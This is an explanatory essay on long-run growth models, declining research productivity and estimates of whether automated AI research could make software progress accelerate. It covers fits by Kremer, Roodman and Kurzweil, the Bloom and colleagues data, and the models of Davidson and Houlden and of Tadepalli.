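Later work also finds breaks. Yakovenko fitted population from 10,000 BCE to 1700 with a curve that would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Around 1700, population growth switched to a path about four times as steep, which would have reached infinity in 2030, but after 2000 population fell below that path. The early part of this result calls for caution because it uses HYDE, whose compilers filled many gaps by interpolation. The break around 1700 also appears in total factor productivity (TFP). Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that TFP rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, with larger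 amounts after about 1650, 1830 and 1930, so the percentage growth rate falls between those dates. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods.

The record looks more like a few large jumps than one smooth curve, though the data before 1500 are too weak to settle the question. A history of jumps does not make another acceleration unlikely. Garfinkel suggests that somebody who knew only that growth had jumped twice might reasonably put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. Hanson assumed that the next growth mode would be faster than industry by about as much as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors. World output would then double every one to two weeks, or within days according to the later version of his paper. But two or three past transitions provide very little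 evidence about the size of the next one, and even less about when it would happen.

### Why growth stopped speeding up

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, with no sign of acceleration. Economists often use the United States to represent the technological frontier, because countries further behind can grow faster by copying.

Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), attributes the end of accelerating growth to falling birth rates. Until the late nineteenth century, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Around 1880, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Output kept growing, but it no longer led to a larger population. Capital and technology still grew with output, but on their own they did not have increasing returns,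 so growth stopped accelerating.

Kremer had already shown that one model can cover both periods. If population takes time to respond to better technology, income per person slowly rises above subsistence. Once people are rich enough to want fewer children, population growth slows. The model matches von Foerster's curve for most of history and then departs from it, without famine or any other disaster. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

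This explanation improves on a new trend line drawn through the recent data because it gives a reason for the old pattern to end. The timing is also about right, since growth in the leading economies stopped rising around 1900. But the explanation makes the long record less useful for forecasting. Kremer's and Roodman's curves describe an economy in which more output leads to more people, and no economy at the frontier works that way today. Davidson argues that AI systems able to replace human workers could restore the feedback loop, with output paying for more AI instead of more children. The historical curve does not show when that will happen, or whether the new loop would be as strong as the old one.

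The change in births better explains why growth stopped accelerating than why it then stayed so steady. Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet growth in output per person hardly changed. In Charles Jones's accounting, more schooling and a rising share of people in research offset much of the effect of slower population growth. If so, growth stayed near 2% partly by luck. Roodman concludes that this steady period may be a pause of a century or so, or the start of a slowdown. Davidson also considers both explosive growth and stagnation plausible.

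### Kurzweil's technology curves

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is mainly about technology, so a flat growth rate in one country's output would not trouble him. Part of his evidence is a chart of milestones, from the first living cells to the personal computer. He plotted how long ago each one happened against the time until the next. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between milestones shrinking towards the present.

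Projections based on historical milestones depend on which milestones someone chooses. Roodman describes a forerunner of the chart from 1947, in which François Meyer picked four upswings in human development, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is roughly 40% of the one before. If they keep shrinking at that average rate, infinitely many upswings will have happened by about 2190. Replacing the upswing of 1100 with the printing press, around 1450, gives a list that is also reasonable, but the same calculation then puts the end point in about 1860, more than three centuries earlier.

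People also remember recent events in more detail. Almost any list of important inventions has many entries from the last two centuries and few from the Bronze Age, so the gaps between entries shrink towards the date the list was written. Someone extrapolating from a list written in 1900 would have predicted an explosion soon after 1900.

Computing prices are much better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. Kurzweil reported that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every three years in the early twentieth century, every two years after 1950 and every year by about 2000. Those doubling times correspond to annual growth of 26%, 41% and 100%, over several generations of technology.

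Computing is still only one technology among many, and Kurzweil chose it knowing how well it had done. A commenter on Garfinkel's post cites studies in which the prices of some products, including certain chemicals, fell exponentially for more than thirty years. Such steady percentage improvement is fairly common, but Kurzweil needs the doublings themselves to come faster and faster. Trends can also change suddenly. In an old forum discussion, *Why are certain trends so precisely exponential*, Carl Shulman remarked that gains in the speed of single processors had dropped off abruptly within five years, just as progress in genomics took off. Someone extrapolating at the time could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which trend they chose.

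A bigger difficulty is that computing has improved far faster than the rest of the economy. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it rises about 33-million-fold in fifty years. At 2% annual growth, income per person rises 2.7-fold over the same period. Advances in computing have so far left the growth rate about where it was, because there was a lot of work that computers did not speed up.

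Official statistics probably miss much of the benefit of new and better products, as Kurzweil's supporters can argue, but the correction is too small to close the gap. De Long adjusted for this by assuming that output rose four times as much between 1800 and 2000 as the standard figures show, which adds only about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. Roodman omitted the adjustment because goods had been getting better and more varied before 1800 too.

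### Dated predictions

If the strong claim were right that smooth curves can predict when future advances will happen, different curves fitted to the same long history should roughly agree on when they reach infinity.

| Fit | Data | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | Population over 2,000 years | 2026 |
| Hanson's hyperbola, for comparison with the growth modes | Output since 2 million BCE | 2004 |
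| Roodman, data to 2000 | Output since 10,000 BCE | 2031 (median) |
| Roodman, data to 2000 with De Long's estimates | Output since 10,000 BCE | 2022 (median) |
| Roodman, data to 2019 | Output since 10,000 BCE | 2047 (median) |
| Roodman, population only | Population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 (median) |
| Yakovenko, early curve | Population from 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 3130 |
| Yakovenko, later curve | Population from 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |

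Several of the dates have already passed. The others depend heavily on the data, and Roodman's median moved 16 years later when the series gained 19 years of figures. Even 2047 looks too early. On a hyperbolic curve without random shocks, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1/(B × g), where g is the current growth rate. With B at 0.55, output would reach infinity in 2047 only if the world economy had already been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, the same curve reaches infinity around 2070.

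Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and does not expect output ever to become infinite. In one simulation, Roodman added natural resources that production uses up. Output still took off, but it collapsed to zero after the resources ran out.

The strong claim therefore fails. The core claim fits the historical record better. Growth is far faster than it was before farming or before industry, and a good explanation for at least part of the increase is that technology supported more people, and so more inventors. The core claim describes the present much less well, because growth at the frontier has not sped up for more than a century.

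## Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Growth at the frontier has stayed near 2% a year while the research effort behind it has grown many times over, so each researcher adds much less to growth than before. β depends on how much less. The best-known measurements are in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which covers the American economy as a whole along with computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms.

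### Measuring the productivity of research

In their 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If raising wheat yields by 2% a year takes 1,000 researchers at first and 4,000 forty years later, research productivity has fallen by three quarters.

Firms usually report how much they spend on research rather than how many researchers they employ, so Bloom and colleagues divide the spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Adjusting only for inflation would bias the result, because wages rise faster than prices as technology improves. A laboratory that kept the same 100 researchers for forty years would spend more and more in inflation-adjusted dollars, so its research would seem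 to be getting less productive even if it still produced 2% growth a year. Dividing by wages also gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as laboratories pay them less.

For the whole economy, research productivity is TFP growth in each decade divided by research effort. Effort is measured from investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, and slower TFP growth contributes less than a factor of two.

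Computer chips show the same pattern without any slowdown in output. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues treat that pace as steady from 1971 to 2014, a period when research effort rose 18-fold.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | Fell 41-fold | 3.4 |
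| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Fell 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | Fell 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | Fell 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | Rose by about two thirds | −0.9 |
| Listed firms, by sales growth | Three decades | 3.8-fold | Fell 9-fold | 1.1 |

Cotton is the one exception, and only if yield research includes work on pesticides and other crop protection. If it includes only seed research, cotton's research productivity fell by a factor of nearly four.

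Bloom and colleagues give no β for medicine because they measure its output in new drugs and years of life saved, which do not grow by a steady percentage. Research effort on new drugs, again measured as spending divided by wages, rose ninefold after 1970, while the yearly number of new drugs showed little trend. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. The figure had been rising before the mid-1980s, though, so research in a field may get easier for a while before it gets harder.

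The results for firms are more representative than the case studies but less precise, since sales can grow for reasons other than new ideas. The main sample also leaves out firms whose sales shrank. When Bloom and colleagues included those firms and counted any growth below 1% as 1%, research productivity still fell about eightfold over three decades.

### Why chips and the whole economy differ so much

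If λ is 1, research productivity equals δ/A^β, so it falls by about β% for each 1% that technology advances. Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of technology therefore gives β:

Whole economy: β = 5.1% / 1.5% = 3.4

Chips: β = 6.8% / 35% = 0.2

The 35% is the continuously compounded rate for a doubling every two years. The returns to research, r, are then 1/β, or about 0.3 for the economy and 5 for chips. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe a rougher method that divides the growth rate of technology by that of research effort. It gives the same answer for chips and 0.35 for the economy.

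Research productivity fell at a faster annual rate for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet β is far lower for chips because they advanced much further. Chip density doubled more than 21 times, and each doubling increased the number of researchers needed for the next by only about 14%. TFP doubled about one and a half times, and each doubling increased the number needed to sustain the same growth rate more than tenfold. Bloom and colleagues think chip research grew so quickly because demand for better chips from many industries made the extra effort worthwhile.

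Part of the gap comes from the choice of units, since a chip with twice as many transistors isn't necessarily twice as useful. If each doubling of density makes a chip only 10% more useful, usefulness grew by about 5% a year, and r is 0.7 instead of 5.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* commentary asks why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Measuring absolute gains instead doesn't change the conclusion for the whole economy. TFP roughly tripled, so the absolute amount that each researcher adds to it still fell about 14-fold. The conclusion for chips reverses, because the number of transistors per chip that each researcher adds in a year rose more than 100,000-fold.

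Growth can explode even while research productivity falls, if better technology increases research effort enough. Suppose each 1% advance in technology raises research effort by s%. The exponent x is then 1 + λs − β, and growth accelerates if s is greater than β/λ, which is 1/r. This threshold is 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. Chip research grew by about 0.2% for each 1% gain in density, just enough to keep progress steady. Had it grown in proportion to density, progress would have exploded even though each percentage gain was getting harder. In the whole economy, research that grew in proportion to TFP would give an s of only 1, far below the 3.4 needed. How large s could become depends on how much work machines take over. AI software has its own value of r, and so its own threshold.

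### Errors in counting research and its output

In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Clancy finds considerable consensus about what the data show, despite intense debate. The disagreements are mostly about whether the data measure the right things and why research productivity has fallen.

It is often unclear which research belongs to which technology. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of light, which has a long and reliable record, but could not work out how to add up the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. In a young field, a narrow count of research also grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing. Research productivity in chips falls 347-fold if only Intel's spending is counted, but eightfold on the most conservative count for the industry. These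 counts put r between 2.6 and 7.3. The Intel figure is the least convincing, since the company did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. But r is well above 1 on every count, as long as transistors are the right measure of output.

TFP is harder to defend as a measure of ideas because some of its growth may come from workers and capital moving to more productive uses. If this reallocation explains a third of TFP growth, technology grew by only 1% a year and r falls from 0.35 to 0.23.

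Other corrections raise r. Better technology also makes it worthwhile to build more machines, and TFP leaves out their contribution. If A is measured so that output per worker is proportional to it, and capital's share of output is one third, technology grew by about 2.25% a year and r is 0.52.

Research may also have shifted towards products whose benefits, such as longer lives, hardly show up in TFP. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that manufacturing firms' share of American patenting fell from more than half in the 1970s to less than a third in the 2010s. Their share of the most original patents fell from 73% to 12%, as firms in information and professional services took over. Productivity is usually harder to measure in services than in manufacturing. Adding the 0.7 percentage points a year from De Long's correction for new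 and better products brings r to 0.69.

Even then, r reaches 1 only if research effort grew by about 3% a year (ninefold in total) instead of 4.3% (23-fold). That is possible if a lot of research in the 1930s went uncounted, for instance because inventors worked on their own. But all of these errors would have to be large and in the same direction. The economy-wide r is probably below 1, though the figure of 0.3 looks more precise than it is.

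### Scarce ideas or weaker markets

A low r could also have causes other than a shortage of good ideas. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues that we should rule these out before drawing conclusions about the nature of ideas. Bloom and colleagues themselves mention two: established firms may do more research just to protect their market position, and governments may fund too little basic research.

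Fort and colleagues measured ideas more directly, using patents and census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose, and so did highly original patents. When a firm increased its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% early in the period and 4.8% towards the end. Growth in a firm's patents was also associated with growth in its sales per worker. This link did not weaken, but the growth that patents did not predict declined.

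Patents cover only some ideas, and changes in patent law can alter the number of patents. Even if patents measured ideas perfectly, the results would be evidence against a β above 1, not against a β above zero. If λ is 1 and β is between 0 and 1, each researcher produces more ideas as technology advances, but percentage growth still gets harder. The link between patents and sales has the same limitation, because it concerns the percentage growth of a firm's stock of patents. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 more to expand its stock by 10%, while a firm with 1,000 needs 100.

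*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in Asterisk, argues that markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth. Better seeds, for example, don't raise crop yields if farmers don't buy them. The article cites research finding that the average American firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share. It also cites research that attributes the problem to lagging firms' failure to catch up with the leaders.

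Weaker markets may well explain some of the recent slowdown, but they can't easily explain the whole decline in research productivity. Research productivity had already fallen about fivefold by the 1960s, before the slowdown began. If it had stayed constant, 23 times the research should have produced 23 times the growth rate. Growth slowed instead, so for markets to be the whole explanation, they would have to have wasted nearly all of the extra ideas.

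The cause still matters for AI. Slow adoption would limit what automated research does for the economy, but a company that uses its discoveries to build its own next AI system doesn't have to wait for others to adopt them. If ideas are getting scarcer, that company will also find it harder to make new discoveries.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, object that if research productivity inside firms were falling by 8–10% a year, managers would have noticed and cut research spending, but it has grown. They estimate that in American manufacturing, the extra output from an additional dollar of accumulated R&D has doubled since the 1970s. They conclude that innovations now become obsolete sooner, as rivals replace them. The early spreadsheet program VisiCalc, for instance, came out in 1979 and soon had more than 18 competitors, before Lotus overtook it in 1983.

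Firms can earn high returns on research even when the economy's research productivity is low. A firm that takes customers from a rival gains all of those sales, while the economy gains only the difference in value between the two products. Markets have also grown. A 1% improvement is worth ten times as much in a market ten times as large, so a firm can profitably use many more researchers to achieve it.

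New fields could also make up for the exhaustion of old ones. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, sorted more than 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. Most topics grew, peaked and declined, but newer ones replaced them and the total kept rising. This is only weak evidence that ideas are as easy to find as before, because counting papers does not measure how much each one adds. The number of authors also grew faster than the number of papers (4.7% a year against 3.2%), though many authors were also publishing more in other journals. In the wider economy, TFP already reflects new products, at least in part, yet research productivity has fallen.

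### Telling duplication from harder ideas

Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1, which means researchers don't duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.75, economy-wide research productivity falls by 4.1% a year instead of a little over 5%. Neither value of λ comes from the data.

If technology and research effort both grow steadily, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from their growth rates. Growth of 4.3% a year in research and 1.5% in TFP could mean that researchers rarely duplicate each other's work and ideas get harder to find quickly, or that there is a lot of duplication and ideas get harder to find slowly. Sudden changes in research effort could help distinguish these explanations, but such changes are rare. Erdil and colleagues report that the data often cannot even reject a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect. They also cite two reviews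 of earlier estimates, which found fairly strong duplication and only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas.

If research effort rises in proportion to technology, the ratio alone determines whether growth explodes. The separate values matter for the first few years after a large increase in research, such as one caused by automated researchers. Each pair of values in the table fits the economy-wide record equally well.

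| λ | β | r | Pace of progress just after a tenfold increase in researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.35 | 10 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 3.2 times as fast |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 1.8 times as fast |

In all three cases, the level of technology eventually reaches about 2.2 times what it would otherwise have been. Much of that gain comes in a short burst when λ is 1, but it is spread over a much longer period when λ is 0.25.

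## When AI research can sustain its own acceleration

In most fields, doing more research requires larger budgets and more graduates. AI software is different because it can do research itself. If better software gets twice as much work out of each computer, the same computers can do twice as much AI research.

The argument for a software intelligence explosion needs four premises:

1. AI systems can do the work of AI researchers.
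2. Better software provides more of this labour from the same hardware.
3. More research labour makes software improve faster.
4. Each improvement adds enough labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one.

If all four are true, AI progress keeps accelerating even when nobody adds hardware or hires more people.

AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, so the first premise is at least partly true. The second and third are hard to dispute in general, and together the three imply a feedback loop. But a feedback loop can also produce steady exponential growth, as in the first nuclear reactor.

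A common argument for rapid progress leaves this out. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Total research effort would therefore grow much faster once AI labour rivals human labour. But much of the growth in AI's cognitive work comes from hardware. The computing power used to train leading models has risen about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Whether software progress could keep accelerating without more chips depends on the fourth premise.

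### The threshold with hardware fixed

Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available to run AI researchers. AI research labour is then C · A, which takes the place of human researchers in the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, the exponent on A is the same as in an economy whose machines do research, so progress again accelerates only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the economy with research machines, output had to pay for more machines to add labour, whereas here better software adds labour as soon as it runs on the existing computers.

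Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec used the same substitution decades ago, in models where AI labour speeds up improvements in computer hardware. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AIs doing the research become more numerous but not smarter. Ord sees the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on improving its own intelligence.

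Two examples show how much the threshold matters. In both, λ is 0.6 and software's first doubling takes 12 months.

| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times as long | 1.11 times as long |
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 13.3 months |
| Third doubling | 10.4 months | 14.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 30.6 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |
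| Later course | Reaches infinity after about 15 years | Keeps growing, at a falling percentage rate |

The first three doublings take 34 months in one case and 40 months in the other. With noisy data, an observer might need several years to tell which side of the threshold AI research was on.

Speed depends on more than r. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.25, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would be only 3% shorter than the last, and the equation would take 29 years to reach infinity. The starting pace matters even more. Software with an r of 0.8 that first doubles its efficiency in one month is about 270 times as efficient after a year, whereas software with an r of 1.2 that takes 12 months to double is twice as efficient.

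Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish the initial speed-up, when AI takes over research from people, from any later acceleration. They give about a 50% chance that software progress would keep accelerating by itself, setting aside obstacles such as regulation and conflict. They would raise this to about 75% if AI also improved chip technology, and to about 90% if robots built the chip factories as well. Those steps would take longer, because adopting new chip technology takes factories months and building new factories takes years.

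Growth in computing power can also make up for an r slightly below 1. If computing power grows at a steady rate, software eventually doubles r/(1 − r) times for every doubling of computing power, or four times if r is 0.8. Software progress would then be exponential and could be very fast, but it would depend on a continuing supply of new chips.

### Estimates of r for software

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, the same method that gave about 0.35 for the whole economy and 5 for chips. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI made a new estimate for AI and collected earlier ones, including two from a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for the research group Epoch AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range in a 2025 report on whether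 automating AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion, and Davidson and Houlden (2025) extended that work in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

| Source | Evidence | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess software | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with corrections | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
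| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates in the table are above 1, but they are not all independent. Eth and Davidson relied heavily on Epoch AI's estimates, as did Davidson and Houlden. Tadepalli's figure is partly based on Epoch AI's data on vision and language models. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, while others are judgements about what is plausible.

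Chess has an unusually clear record. Erdil and colleagues follow Stockfish, an open-source program, from 2013 to 2024, and measure its efficiency by how much less computing power it needs to play at a given strength. Efficiency rose fairly steadily apart from a sudden jump in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks. They estimate r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the data do not rule out a value slightly above 1. As with chips, it is also unclear what to count as research effort.

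Epoch AI's researchers found higher figures for other kinds of software, including 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources) and 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden regard the vision data as the best available and start from there. They then make several corrections for the differences between past research by people and future research by AI on a fixed stock of hardware.

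| Correction | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate: efficiency of training vision models | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers lose the easy gains that each new scale of hardware brought | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

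The corrections are as large as r itself. The first doubles r because Davidson and Houlden count any improvement that speeds up research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, so they choose 2. Without this doubling, the remaining corrections would bring r to 0.6.

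As a check, Davidson and Houlden also estimate r without counting gains in capability, and get a value between 1 and 2. This estimate leaves out the last three corrections in the table, which together reduce r by 70% and would bring it down to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for an r above 1 therefore depends heavily on how much research benefits from gains in capability, which is the hardest part to measure.

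They also halve λ/β to get r, because they assume that labour accounts for only half of software progress and computing power for experiments accounts for the rest. Their median values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β therefore give an r of 1.2 instead of 2.4. The figure to compare with the threshold is 1.2, because it allows for a fixed supply of computing power.

### How fast software could improve

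Davidson and Houlden simulate progress after AI takes over all the research at an AI company. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each researcher. Each system is as capable as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. Progress speeds up by much less, because researchers duplicate each other's work and need computing power for experiments. In an earlier survey, five AI researchers estimated that such systems would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. A simple model gives a 15-fold speed-up for software alone. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because less capable systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

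After that initial speed-up, progress accelerates or slows depending on r, which falls steadily until software can improve no further. They assume that the limit is between 6 and 16 factors of ten away. The simulations produce these results:

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

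A year's worth of progress is what better software and more hardware together brought in a typical recent year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software contributed half of it, so three years' worth in one year from software alone requires software to improve six times as fast as before.

If every input takes its median value, their equations give about 26 doublings of software in the first year after AI takes over the research, up from a previous rate of four a year. Nearly all of this increase comes from the initial speed-up. The first doubling takes about 11 days, and later ones never take less than about 10. After seven or eight doublings, r falls below 1 and progress starts to slow. If r starts at 0.8 instead of 1.2, software still doubles about 15 times in the first year. Over the first year or so, the size of the initial speed-up can therefore matter more than whether r is above 1.

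Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that progress will initially keep accelerating. This estimate follows almost entirely from the range they chose for r, which they treat as equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, 58% of the range is above 1. They call the whole model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in its exact numbers.

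The distance to the limits of software is even more uncertain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while it learns over 30 years. It assumes that developers would use about 10^28 operations to train the first AI that can take over AI research, which leaves room for a 10,000-fold gain before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Its figures for further gains from better data, better learning algorithms and closer coordination are guesses. In an online discussion, one of its authors accepted that the simulations greatly understate this uncertainty, and that a wider range would leave more room for very dramatic explosions.

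The simulations also begin only once AI can replace every researcher. A variant in which the speed-up builds gradually over five years raises the chance of ten years' progress within one year to 32%. Its software is less advanced at the start, so it also has a higher initial r and more distant limits.

### Why AI needs both capability and efficiency

A simple model of research labour adds all researchers together, so enough weak researchers can match any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research because it implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI system could do anything a much better one can.

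Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. Doing one of those tasks better also counts as a gain in efficiency, because Tadepalli treats better work as equivalent to more work. In the model, a fixed number of people do the remaining tasks, and the amount of hardware is also fixed.

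The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When it is below 1, every task is essential. Writing code faster, for example, can't fully make up for a shortage of good experiments. Let L be the number of human researchers, X the amount of AI labour measured in researchers, and H the share of tasks that only people can do. Two ceilings then limit total research effort:

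R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / H^(1/(1−σ))

Efficiency raises the first ceiling by increasing X, and capability raises the second by reducing H. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the second ceiling is 5.9 times L if AI can do half of all research tasks. Even a billion copies of that AI would raise research effort less than sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be about 370 times L.

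If AI can do every task but the available computers supply only as much labour as the human researchers do, research effort can at most double. Letting AI take on more kinds of task without making it more efficient spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

For progress to keep accelerating, both ceilings have to rise quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new ideas. In the model, each 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and reduces H by μ%. The two returns are:

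Efficiency returns: r_E = λη/β

Capability returns: r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

A software intelligence explosion occurs only if capability returns and efficiency returns are both above 1. If capability returns are too low, AI becomes extremely productive at some tasks, but progress is limited by how quickly people can do the rest. If efficiency returns are too low, AI can do almost everything, but the supply of AI labour grows too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. This second outcome resembles semi-endogenous growth with a constant population.

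In this model, progress can explode even though AI never takes over every task. For that to happen, the human share, H, must shrink fast enough, but it need not reach zero. If AI did take over every task, human labour would no longer limit progress, and only efficiency returns would matter.

### Tadepalli's estimates

Efficiency returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. As continuously compounded rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86:

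r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses estimates of models' time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon among leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

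To turn this into a share of research tasks, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Tadepalli then uses the time people took to complete METR's test tasks to estimate how much research time goes to long tasks. On this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Better software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and more computing power for the rest. Counting only the software part gives capability returns of 3.45.

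Both returns are above 1, though efficiency returns are only slightly above it. Tadepalli then drew each input at random from a range of plausible values 200,000 times and checked how often both conditions held.

| Returns above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws above 1 from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because the evidence is too noisy and too focused on the past to support a precise probability. Any wide range centred close to 1 would put roughly half of its draws above 1, however poor the data.

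The comparison between the two conditions is more robust because it doesn't depend on exactly where the threshold lies. Efficiency returns are lower in 80% of draws, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle to an explosion, at least as this model defines it.

### The weakest inputs

Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of Tadepalli's uncertainty about whether progress explodes, while learning all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. Progress explodes in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

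Tadepalli's rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Dividing each estimate by the growth of research staff shows how much the result depends on which one is used.

| Evidence on efficiency | Gain per year | Weight | r_E from this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running language models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
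| Computing needed to train vision models | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The cost of running models gets the most weight because it determines how many AI researchers the existing hardware can support. But the estimate of that cost comes from the prices of a small set of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022, and the training estimates go back to about 2012, so the ratio combines growth rates from different periods.

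The lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. Efficiency rose nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and they attributed all but a factor of 2.6 to changes whose benefits depend on how much computing power is used. This is a serious problem for a forecast that assumes fixed hardware. If software became more efficient largely because companies were building larger systems, it might improve much more slowly once hardware stopped growing. Davidson and Houlden lower their r for a similar reason, but only from 3 to 1.7.

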